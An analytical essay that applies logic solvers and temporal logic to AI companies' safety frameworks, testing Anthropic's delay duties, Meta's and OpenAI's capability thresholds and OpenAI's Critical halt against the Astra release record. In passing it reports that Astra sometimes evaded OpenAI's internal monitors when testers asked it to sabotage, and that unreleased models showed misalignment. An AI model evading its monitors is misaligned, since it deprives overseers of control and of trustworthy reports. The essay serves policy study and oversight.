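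The tool also reported many errors that were not there. In *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*, Czerny and Heimdahl compare the conditions for downgrading a nearby aircraft to "other traffic" with the conditions for classifying it as a threat. The two sets of conditions should never both hold at once, but the tool reported more than four million combinations in which they did.

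All four million reports came from one missing fact. The encoding had one variable for whether the other aircraft was reporting its altitude and a separate record of its reporting status, which could be "yes", "lost" or "no". Nothing linked the two, so the tool allowed scenarios in which an aircraft was reporting its altitude while its status was "lost". Once the researchers added the link, every report disappeared. A theorem prover, a program that constructs logical proofs, had run for more than a day on the original problem without finishing. With the link added, it finished in 45 seconds.

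Other false alarms arise when a tool treats related statements as independent. The statements x − y > 1200 and x ≤ 1200 + y cannot both be true, but a tool that represents them as unrelated predicates will check a scenario where both are true. Tools that can handle arithmetic avoid this mistake. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, an experience report on a large avionics system, concludes that theorem proving is often needed to avoid large numbers of false reports.

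Czerny and Heimdahl also checked fourteen other pairs of conditions. Five passed immediately. For each of the other nine, the theorem prover still reported between one and 46 problems, and the researchers' own inspection seemed to confirm them. The people who maintained the requirements then explained that they read the notation as giving precedence to a transition out of a higher-level state over one out of a lower-level state. Under that reading, none of the conflicts existed.

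Anyone checking a company's policy from outside should expect something similar. The first results will probably reveal facts missing from the encoding, and some of the rest may depend on conventions that only the company knows, so it would be sensible to show the company the scenarios before calling any of them a fault.

### When Anthropic has promised to delay

Appendix A of the RSP is short enough to check in full. It describes what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors, and two of these commitments include a duty to delay. The encoding is again only a demonstration.

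- H: Anthropic has developed a highly capable model or will imminently do so.
- L: Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model.
- S: Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or will soon develop one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained.

If H ∧ L is true, Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong safety argument of its own (the lead duty). If H ∧ S is true, it must delay as needed until its overall risk reduction is at least as good as its competitors' (the matching duty). "As needed" means that a company that already meets the standard does not have to delay.

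Using H in both triggers is an interpretive choice. Anthropic mentions models that it "will imminently develop" only in connection with the lead duty. It applies the matching duty to "our highly capable frontier models", which could mean only models that already exist.

| H | L | S | Duty to delay as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | lead and matching |
| true | true | false | lead |
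| true | false | true | matching |
| true | false | false | none |
| false | true or false | true or false | none |

The last row stands for four scenarios. A completeness query over the whole table therefore returns five gaps, but four of them involve no highly capable model, and Anthropic did not write these duties for that situation. Adding H to the query leaves one:

H ∧ ¬L ∧ ¬S

The third commitment in the appendix does not close this gap. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match that safeguard but "will not necessarily delay".

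One careless competitor is enough to create the gap. Suppose a rival will soon have a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe. Then L is false because of the rival's progress, and S is false because of its poor safeguards, however careful everyone else is. Both are also false if Anthropic cannot find out what its competitors are doing, because L and S are statements about Anthropic's evidence.

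### Whether the gap is a defect

Anthropic left this case open on purpose. Its stated reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

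Anthropic also writes that the appendix does not prevent it from taking precautions in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. The changelog lists this as an April 2026 addition and describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications. The addition gives May(delay) and perhaps a duty to consider delaying, but not Ought(delay), so a solver would still report the gap. However, readers now know how to interpret the cases the appendix omits, as they do with the A-7's transition tables.

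Anthropic's reason does not cover the whole gap, however. Let R mean that a competitor without adequate safeguards has a highly capable model or will soon have one. The argument about careless competitors setting the pace applies only if R is true. If asked for a scenario in which R is false and no duty to delay applies, the solver finds one:

H ∧ ¬L ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬R

For example, Anthropic might be far ahead of its competitors but not know it because it can't see their work. A delay would not let a careless developer take the lead, yet Anthropic would have no duty to delay. It would argue that it can act only on what it knows, and that a wrong guess could bring about the outcome it fears. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and promises to use its best judgment.

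A drafter could reverse the burden of proof by having Anthropic promise to delay as needed unless it has strong evidence that R is true. Anthropic could then continue when it has strong evidence of a careless competitor, but not when it merely doesn't know whether one exists. It would also have to delay in some cases where a careless competitor exists but Anthropic lacks strong evidence of it. A solver can list the scenarios in which the two versions differ, but people have to decide which mistake would be worse.

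The answer "none" in the table also refers only to delay, and other parts of the RSP still apply in the gap. If Anthropic judges that the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own systems add relatively little to the risk from others, its Risk Report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the two officers who approve every report. The result of a completeness check therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer. A check of who must approve the report would find an answer in every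 one of these scenarios.

### A claim about competitors who do not exist

S contains a claim about *all* competitors who have a highly capable model or will soon develop one. With ∀c for "for every competitor c", the claim is:

∀c (has(c) → safe(c))

Here has(c) means that competitor c has such a model or will soon develop one, and safe(c) means that c can make a strong argument for safety. If no competitor has or will soon have such a model, has(c) is false for every c, and the claim is vacuously true because no competitor can be a counterexample.

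Good evidence that Anthropic has no such competitors is therefore also evidence for the claim in S. If the encoder adds this link as L → S, the second row of the table becomes impossible, and the matching duty applies whenever the lead duty does. This is odd but harmless, because the matching duty requires Anthropic to do at least as well as "these competitors", which it does automatically when there are none. The lead duty still requires a strong safety argument.

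The link depends on assumptions Anthropic has not written down. Anthropic requires "clear" evidence in L and "strong" evidence in S but does not rank the two words, so the encoder must assume that clear evidence is at least as good as strong evidence. The encoder must also assume that evidence for a statement counts equally as evidence for whatever follows from it.

L also has a gap in its wording, because it covers only competitors who "will soon develop" a highly capable model, whereas S also covers those who already have one. Read literally, L could be true when a rival has such a model and no other competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic clearly did not intend this, since it calls the scenario "Anthropic in the lead" and ends the duty once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. An encoder can repair L by adding competitors who already have such a model, and should record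 the change.

Vacuous truth is harmless here because the claim about competitors triggers a duty. It would be dangerous if the same claim released Anthropic from a duty. Suppose the policy allowed Anthropic to skip its own safety argument whenever all such competitors had strong safeguards. If there were no such competitors, Anthropic could skip the argument even though it would then have the most time to make one. The message queue in the Zelkova example was open to the world for the same reason. Drafters can avoid the problem by also requiring that at least one such competitor exists.

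### A trigger that a rival's model can switch off

Both duties in Appendix A pass the reachability check, since the table contains scenarios in which each applies. The check is easy to pass because the solver accepts any scenario that the facts allow, however unlikely. Anthropic may seldom have strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards, for example. A trigger that is reachable when a company writes its policy can also become unreachable later.

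Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, an earlier policy, illustrates how this could happen. Its thresholds depended on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios that Meta had identified as possible routes to catastrophe. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta would stop development.

Three predicates are enough to test the word "uniquely":

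- M: Meta's model makes the attack possible.
- C: a competitor's model that attackers can use makes it possible.
- O: other existing tools make it possible.

On a narrow reading, Meta's model uniquely enables the attack if M ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬O is true. The trigger is reachable, because nothing so far prevents M from being true while C and O are false. Now suppose that attackers can use a competitor's model that is at least as capable as Meta's. This adds the fact M → C, and the query becomes:

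(M → C) ∧ M ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬O

It has no solution, so the trigger cannot apply as long as the competitor keeps up, however dangerous Meta's model becomes. If the competitor had adopted the same rule and its model were no more capable than Meta's, its own trigger would not apply either. Both companies could then release a model that makes the attack possible, because neither model would *uniquely* enable it.

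A broader reading avoids this result. Meta wrote that "frontier AI", not a particular model, would uniquely enable the scenario. If the phrase refers to the technology as a whole, it includes the competitor's model, and the comparison is with a world that has no frontier AI. The trigger for Meta's model is then M ∧ ¬O, regardless of the competitor's model. The two readings give different results when M and C are true and O is false. Meta's next sentence refers to "a frontier AI" reaching the threshold, which suggests a single model, but that is weak evidence about what "uniquely" was meant to exclude.

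Meta has since changed the wording, and the thresholds in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* depend on whether frontier AI would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Two models can both contribute substantially, so an equally capable competing model no longer makes the trigger unreachable by definition. But the new phrase is vaguer, and the old problem could return if an assessor compares Meta's model with what attackers could already do using a competitor's. The measured contribution may then be close to zero.

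### Fixed and moving baselines

The assessor therefore needs a baseline, which is the set of tools to compare the model against. A moving baseline consists of the tools available at the time of the assessment, including competitors' models, while a fixed baseline consists of those available on a specified date.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for its High biological and chemical threshold. A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI applies a similar test when deciding which categories of capability to track: the harm must be impossible using existing tools and resources, "e.g., available as of 2021", without access to frontier AI. OpenAI notes that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its criteria for tracking a category.

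Anthropic uses a later date in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without the footnote, the word could mean "without this model but with every competitor's", and an equally capable competing model could then prevent the threshold from applying.

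Moving baselines have another weakness, which appears even without a rival of equal ability. Suppose testers score how far a novice can get towards building a weapon, and a trigger applies when a model raises the score by at least 20 points. With the tools of 2021, a novice scores 10. Four models then appear, from any mixture of companies:

| Model | Novice's score | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over the previous best tool |
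|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Third | 55 | 45 | 15 |
| Fourth | 70 | 60 | 15 |

The trigger applies from the second model onwards with the fixed baseline, but it never applies with the moving baseline, because each model is only slightly better than the last. The numbers are invented, but any steady series of small improvements would have the same effect.

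The baseline date also affects when the trigger applies. If the first model in the table had appeared in 2023, a 2023 baseline would start at 25, and the trigger would apply only from the third model onwards. Help that the best models of 2023 could already provide counts towards OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. This does not make Anthropic's policy weaker than OpenAI's, since the two thresholds cover different attackers and weapons.

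Some thresholds give no date for comparison. Anthropic does not specify what "significantly help" is compared with in its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's High cyber threshold refers to removing "existing bottlenecks". If "existing" meant bottlenecks that remain at the time of the assessment, then once one model had removed them all, no later model could reach the threshold. OpenAI evidently does not read it this way, because it treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High several months after GPT-5.3-Codex.

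OpenAI again uses a fixed year, 2024, as the baseline for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. One way to reach Critical is to achieve a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

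Fixed baselines have drawbacks too. Testers have to estimate what people could do with the tools of 2021, which becomes harder as those tools disappear and people get used to newer ones. The trigger also still applies after the capability has become common, when one company's safeguards may do little to reduce the total risk.

Anthropic addresses that second problem by considering the comparison with competitors later, when it decides whether to go ahead. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. It may still continue, but it has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. If a company builds the same comparison into the threshold, the duty never arises and the company may not have to explain anything.

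## Checking pauses, deadlines and exit conditions

The checks described so far treat a scenario as a snapshot, which can show that a model has reached a threshold and that its developer has safeguards, but not which came first. Pauses and deadlines depend on that order, so checking them requires a logic that includes time.

### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic describes histories, which are sequences of snapshots, such as one for each day. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 that programmers use it to reason about software that keeps running. Its main operators are:

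- **always p**: p is true today and on every later day.
- **eventually p**: p is true today or on some later day.
- **p until q**: q is true today or on some later day, and p is true on every day before that.

The third operator requires q to happen at some point, which the English word "until" does not. A company that promises to halt development until its safeguards are ready has not promised that they will ever be ready. An encoder should therefore use a weaker operator, written here as "p unless q", which is also true if p stays true forever.

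| What the company does | Halted until ready | Halted unless ready |
|---|---|---|
| Halts, gets the safeguards ready, then resumes | true | true |
| Halts and never gets the safeguards ready | false | true |
| Halts, resumes, then gets the safeguards ready | false | false |

No finite record can disprove a promise that something will "eventually" happen, because it may still happen later, whereas one violation is enough to disprove an "always". For example, OpenAI wrote on 18 August 2026 that it "will evolve" its Preparedness Framework but gave no date, so it can take as long as it likes without breaking that promise. If it had set a deadline, a record could show that it had missed it.

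A model checker is a program that takes a description of how a system can move from one state to the next and searches every possible history for one that breaks a formula. It can cover endless histories because a system with a limited number of states must eventually return to a state it has already been in. Engineers have used model checkers on circuits and communication protocols for decades. For a safety framework, the description would cover events such as deploying an AI model, testing it and publishing a finding. When the events have already happened, the program only has to check one history against the formula.

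### Promises that depend on other people

Promises are satisfiable if there is at least one possible history in which the company keeps them all. This is a weak requirement, because that history may depend on luck. Promises are realizable if the company has a strategy for keeping them all whatever happens outside its control. This can be tested as a game in which, each day, something happens that the company doesn't control, such as a surprising test result, and the company responds. The company wins if it keeps every promise. To set up the game, the encoder has to mark each predicate as something the company controls or something it doesn't.

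Anthropic promises a full external review of significantly redacted reports on highly capable models. This promise is satisfiable but may not be realizable, because once Anthropic has such a model, it may have no strategy that guarantees it can keep the promise. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, reasons to be candid and no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. In some histories, every qualified reviewer declines or the Trust approves none of them. Anthropic could avoid the duty by redacting less, but the law may forbid that.

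If the encoder adds the assumption that some qualified reviewer will always accept and finish the review, the promise becomes realizable. The assumption is plausible but not trivial, since Anthropic writes that no well-established organizations exist for this kind of work. A neighbouring promise is worded more safely because Anthropic commits only to *ask* reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, which it can do whatever the reviewers decide.

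### OpenAI's promise to halt

The most important pause in a current framework is the one OpenAI attaches to its Critical thresholds. In the cybersecurity row, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The following encoding is a demonstration, and OpenAI has not endorsed it.

- T: the model reaches the Critical threshold.
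- E: OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard.
- D: OpenAI is developing the model further.

always (T → (¬D unless E))

This formula describes a compliant history, so a breach makes it false. If E is already true on the day T becomes true, the halt has zero length. A company that specifies its safeguards early enough therefore never has to stop. OpenAI may have intended this, since it gives the company a reason to prepare.

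T, E and D each leave the encoder a choice.

T could mean that the model has reached the threshold, whether or not anyone knows it. The promise is then unrealizable for a company that keeps developing models, because the company cannot respond to something it has not discovered. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a model may cross the threshold weeks before anyone finds out. The problem does not arise if T instead becomes true when OpenAI determines that the model is Critical, or as soon as OpenAI cannot rule that out.

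The framework partly supports the determination reading. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards even without a formal determination. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the model needs additional safeguards during development. The halt appears only in the rows for models that meet the Critical definition, so it looks like the last of three steps. However, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and it would be odd for OpenAI to be less cautious about Critical, which is more dangerous.

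The choice for E is whether specifying safeguards is enough or whether they must also be in place. The cybersecurity row favours the weaker reading. It contains the extra word "standards", which the biological and self-improvement rows lack, and a company can write a standard without meeting it. But elsewhere in the framework OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development" for any system at Critical. With P for "such safeguards are in place", this adds a second formula:

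always ((T ∧ D) → P)

Together, the formulas allow development to resume only when E and P are both true, so the choice matters less than it seems to, unless someone reads the second passage as an explanation of the first. A more serious problem is that OpenAI has not written down a Critical standard. Its appendices list security practices and illustrative safeguards for High but not for Critical, so E and P are both judgment predicates. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

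The third choice is what counts as development. D could cover every use of the model inside the company, any training that might make it more capable, or only the largest training runs. OpenAI also does not specify whether the halt covers a successor that it trains from the same model.

### A halt that could never end

The widest reading of "development" can trap a company. OpenAI's framework lists training a model to refuse dangerous requests among its possible safeguards, and OpenAI relied on such training for Astra. Suppose that:

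- all training counts as development,
- the halt lasts until adequate safeguards are in place, and
- no safeguards are adequate unless the model has had further safety training.

OpenAI could then end the halt only by training the model, which the halt forbids. A model checker would find no compliant history in which the halt ends once it has begun. In the terms used earlier, the halt's exit condition is unreachable. A snapshot check would miss this, because the rules allow a model to have good safeguards on a particular day, even though no permitted sequence of steps leads from the halt to that state.

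A drafter can avoid this problem by exempting safety training and the tests needed to show that safeguards work. OpenAI did something similar in August when it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its more secure environments.

Under its framework, OpenAI may also adjust the level of safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a commentary posted in May 2026, calls this an "escape hatch". That is a fair description for the halt, because lowering the required level could make the exit condition easier to meet. The public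 record contains no sign that OpenAI used this provision for Astra.

### Testing the promise against the Astra record

OpenAI published enough about Astra to test several interpretations of the halt. The dates below come from its posts, beginning with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach in July | It paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
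| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical capability, and was pausing Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Some Astra training and evaluations met the controls, many other workloads remained paused, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold, and its safeguards were sufficient for release |
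| 3 September | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI dates it from the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, and has not published its start and end dates. The pause may have been partly or wholly over by 7 August, when OpenAI first announced that Astra might be Critical. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that OpenAI then took extra time for safety. That claim is broader than OpenAI's posts, which describe a pause in some kinds of training.

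The next table applies five readings to this record. It takes OpenAI's statements as accurate and accepts its judgment that its safeguards were adequate.

| The halt begins when | The halt ends when safeguards are | Development means | Did OpenAI comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI determines that Astra is Critical | specified, or in place | any work on Astra | Yes |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | specified | any work on Astra | Unclear |
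| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | in place for the piece of work concerned | any work on Astra | Yes |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | in place for all work on Astra | any work on Astra | No |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | in place for all work on Astra | only large training runs | Unclear |

Under the first reading, the halt could not begin before 1 September. By then OpenAI had already judged its safeguards sufficient, so it never had to stop. It had restarted the large run four days earlier. This reading lets the company control when the halt starts, because the framework sets no deadline for the Safety Advisory Group to decide. The group can ask for deeper research instead of deciding, and OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a determination.

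Under the second reading, whether a halt was due depends on what OpenAI had written down by 7 August. That day it listed isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and several other controls. If the list summarised a full Critical specification, no halt was due. If OpenAI finished the specification later, it was required to halt completely until then, and it appears from the record that it did not. OpenAI described its measures on 7 August as steps to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely", so it was evidently planning to continue.

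OpenAI's conduct fits the third reading best, since it stopped the work that lacked the new controls and let the rest continue. The fourth reading requires all work to wait until every workload is secure. OpenAI did not meet it, because some Astra training was running on 18 August while other workloads still awaited the controls. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the fifth, because it wrote that it had held back "certain" larger runs without saying whether others went ahead.

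The third reading is a sensible safety rule, but it is hard to find in the words "halt further development". A reader would expect a halt to stop more than the work that fails a security check. Still, the record does not establish a breach, because the determination reading has reasonable support in the text and OpenAI complied with the commitment under that reading.

Press reports blurred the same distinctions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown on 7 August as something the framework required until OpenAI had the right safeguards "in place", which combines the early trigger with the stricter exit condition. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI's post of the same day referred only to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. Under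 the determination reading, such evidence would not be enough to require the halt.

OpenAI also had reasons for slowing down beyond the clause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company may pause for several reasons at once, so an observer cannot tell from the pause alone which rule, if any, the company was following.

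The "yes" answers in the table are only as reliable as OpenAI's judgment of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra followed security restrictions better than its predecessor and that the company had added monitoring and tighter isolation. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary, agrees that Astra is Critical and accepts that OpenAI is using the monitoring, but expects it to be less effective. A formula cannot settle that dispute, because P is an input to it.

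According to the same commentary, the pauses will probably not matter much. It quotes OpenAI's statement that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, was showing "unprecedented performance" on its benchmarks. If a developer can train a stronger model within days of resuming, a pause of a few weeks does little good unless the safeguards improve during it. This objection is about the strength of the promise, so it would apply even if OpenAI had kept the promise under every reading of it.

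One forecast in the framework failed. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical, which can be formalized as "no Critical model unless the framework has changed". Astra reached Critical while the 2025 text was still in force. This broke no obligation, because OpenAI wrote "we expect". The update might have defined the Critical standard, which would have made the August record much easier to judge.

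### Delays that outlast their trigger

The word "until" also changes the earlier analysis of Anthropic's promises to delay. In the table for Appendix A of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the lead duty applied whenever Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. But Anthropic promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so the duty, once begun, can continue after that evidence has weakened.

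Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model throughout and has not yet made a strong safety argument:

| Month | Anthropic's evidence that no competitor is close | Does Anthropic believe it has a significant lead? | Duty in the snapshot encoding | Duty in the temporal encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | yes | delay | delay |
| 2 | suggestive | yes | none | delay |
| 3 | weak | no | none | none |

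The temporal encoding follows the text more closely. It also gives Anthropic a stronger duty in the second month, when a snapshot would wrongly show a gap. But Anthropic can end the duty by changing its mind, because the policy requires clear evidence for the duty to begin and sets no standard of evidence for abandoning the belief it depends on.

The matching duty, which concerns competitors with strong safety measures, raises the same question as OpenAI's halt. Anthropic will delay until it is "able" to match those competitors' overall risk reduction, so the delay could end before Anthropic has matched it. Anthropic fills this gap with a separate promise that it "will meet or exceed" their standard, as OpenAI's framework does with another sentence.

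### How long a new model can go unreported

Checking a deadline involves calculating the time between events as well as checking their order. For example, Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added the coverage date in July 2026 so that its staff would not have to work very recent changes into a report at short notice.

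Suppose a report has a coverage date of 1 January 2027 and appears on 31 January. Anthropic starts using a new model internally on 2 January, one day too late for the report to cover it. The next report is due by 31 July, so the public could wait 210 days for an account of the model's risks.

Another clause can shorten the wait. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has already analysed publicly. With operators that count days, the rule is:

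always (determination → publication within 30 days)

What the policy lacks is a rule of the form:

always (internal deployment → decision within k days)

The 30-day clock starts when Anthropic makes the determination, and nothing in the policy requires it to decide by a particular date. In the example, the wait depends on when it does so:

| Anthropic makes the determination on | Public analysis due by | Longest wait after deployment |
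|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 11 February | 40 days |
| 12 April | 12 May | 130 days |
| 15 July | 31 July, in the next Risk Report | 210 days |
| no date | no date | no limit |

The last row shows that seven months is not a true maximum. A Risk Report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that the model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than those in a prior report. If Anthropic never reaches that conclusion about a model and never releases it, the model need not appear in any report. This is reasonable for a harmless model, but it also means there is no date by which the public must be told about a dangerous model that Anthropic has not finished assessing.

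Several other provisions limit the problem:

- **Public release.** Every Risk Report covers all publicly deployed models. If Anthropic releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis when it does so.
- **Autonomous research.** Anthropic will always count a model as posing significantly greater risks if it is deploying the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This minimum appears in the passage on the scope of Risk Reports. If it also applies to the separate analyses, deploying such a model could itself start the 30-day clock.
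- **Later review.** A Risk Report must discuss decisions, made between reports, to deploy models internally. This improves accountability but does not bring the date forward.
- **Internal oversight.** The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic regularly briefs the Trust. These people may learn of a risk early, although the public does not.

The provision on later review covers decisions about "in-scope models", which Anthropic defines as models deployed on the report's coverage date. Suppose Anthropic used a model internally from February to May and then retired it. Read literally, the provision would not require a report with a July coverage date to include decisions about that model. But the provision is meant to catch decisions made between reports, so Anthropic probably intends to include them. Replacing "in-scope models" with a description that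 covers the whole period between reports would remove the doubt.

Anthropic could close the main gap by promising to decide, within 14 days of deploying a model internally, whether it poses the greater risks. This would limit the wait for a dangerous model to 44 days. But testing may be inconclusive after 14 days, so a promise to reach a correct finding by then might not be realizable. The policy would also need a default, such as treating an undecided model as one that poses the greater risks, so that Anthropic could always comply.

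OpenAI already uses a rule of this form for much shorter periods. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule has a deadline for the decision and a cautious default if the deadline passes, but OpenAI's Critical halt has neither.

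### Triggers that arrive late

A company can act promptly on a trigger and still act too late if the trigger applies only once the danger is well advanced. One of the two branches of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has this weakness, because it is met only after generational improvements (such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3) have come five times as fast as in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) "sustainably for several months".

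If the pace has to last for k months before T becomes true, the halt cannot begin until k months after the acceleration. During that time, progress continues at five times its 2024 speed:

| Meaning of "several months" | Progress before the trigger, at 2024 speed | New generations completed, at four weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 6 |

*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* reaches a similar result. It takes "several" to mean six months and estimates that OpenAI would make roughly three years' worth of progress before the trigger applied. Six months at five times the pace gives two and a half years' worth, and any progress while the pace was building up would add to that. The estimate assumes that the acceleration stops at five times, which the commentary describes as unlikely.

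An interruption could delay the trigger further. Suppose the pace must hold for six months without a break, and a company has five fast months, one slow month and then five more fast months. The company would have made more than four years of progress at 2024 speed, but the branch would never have applied. OpenAI could avoid this result by reading "sustainably" as a forecast that the company can keep up the pace, which the text equally supports. The trigger could then apply much earlier.

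OpenAI acknowledges that this branch comes late by calling it a "lagging indicator". The other branch, the "leading indicator", is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and either branch is enough for a model to reach Critical. The commentary argues that the leading indicator also comes too late, because a model must already do AI research better than the best humans. It adds that OpenAI names no test for recognising such an agent. OpenAI does provide some earlier protection, because it requires additional safeguards during development, though not a halt, when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

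The long window reduces false alarms, which are likely because progress comes in bursts and measurement is imprecise. According to the commentary, the research group Epoch AI put its estimate for one trend in the efficiency of training algorithms between 4.5 and 14.3 months. A shorter window would apply sooner, but a brief burst or a measurement error would be more likely to trigger a halt.

Anthropic handles the timing differently, because its doubling test counts progress that the company observes *or expects*. Anthropic therefore does not have to wait for a year of doubled progress before it acts. However, the trigger then depends on a forecast, which two informed people may make differently.

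The commentary proposes a trigger based on a model's current ability. A developer would halt when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. METR measures this kind of "time horizon". In May, the commentary assumed that the horizon doubles about every three and a half months, which would have given developers roughly two years to prepare. The trigger could apply on the day of the measurement, without waiting for months of rapid progress. But testers would need tasks long enough to measure a two-month horizon, and a deadline for running the tests. Otherwise the delay would come from the testing instead.

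## Finding obligations that conflict

A company can write clear triggers and workable deadlines and still promise two things it cannot do together. In the toy policy, the company had to both withhold and release the same model. Real policies rarely contradict themselves so openly, and many clauses that seem to clash are compatible. A checker therefore needs an exact definition of a conflict.

### What counts as a conflict

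A conflict is a possible scenario in which no available action meets all obligations in force. The scenario contains what the company cannot choose at that moment, such as a model's abilities or a reviewer's objection. The actions are what it can choose, such as releasing the model. Let K(s) mean that the background facts allow scenario s, and let O(s, a) mean that action a meets every obligation in force in s. With ∃s for "there is a scenario s" and ∀a for "for every available action a", a conflict exists if:

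∃s (K(s) ∧ ∀a ¬O(s, a))

The simplest way to search for a conflict is to fix a scenario and have the solver search for an action that meets every obligation. No such action exists in scenario 5 of the toy policy, so the obligations conflict there. The solver finds one in each of the other seven scenarios, including scenario 8, where no rule applies and any action is acceptable.

For this query, the encoder can write each obligation as a statement that the company does what it promised. This rules out breaches, which is acceptable because the query only checks whether the company can keep all its promises at once. Permissions cannot create this kind of conflict, because the company can always decline to use them.

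One document can be stricter than another without conflicting with it. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by the day it takes effect. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change to the framework the law covers, with a justification. Anthropic can satisfy both by publishing the change and its justification on the effective date.

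A rule and its exception can also look like a conflict. For example, Anthropic will share Risk Reports with external reviewers but may redact what the law forbids it to disclose. Leaving that exception out of the formal version will produce a conflict between the policy and the law that isn't in the original text.

A duty doesn't conflict with another merely because it is expensive or disruptive to carry out. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, and it warned Astra's users that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Neither effect prevents OpenAI from doing what it promised. OpenAI also says it is "committed to ensuring that the benefits of AI are broadly accessible". That sentence would conflict with OpenAI's limits on Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities if an encoder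 treated it as a duty to give everyone full access, but not if the encoder treated it as a goal.

### How a solver names the clauses responsible

When no action satisfies every clause of a policy, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory by itself. The encoder labels each formula, and the solver returns the labels of the formulas it used to derive the contradiction. If the policy has a hundred clauses, this helps more than learning only that no action satisfies them all.

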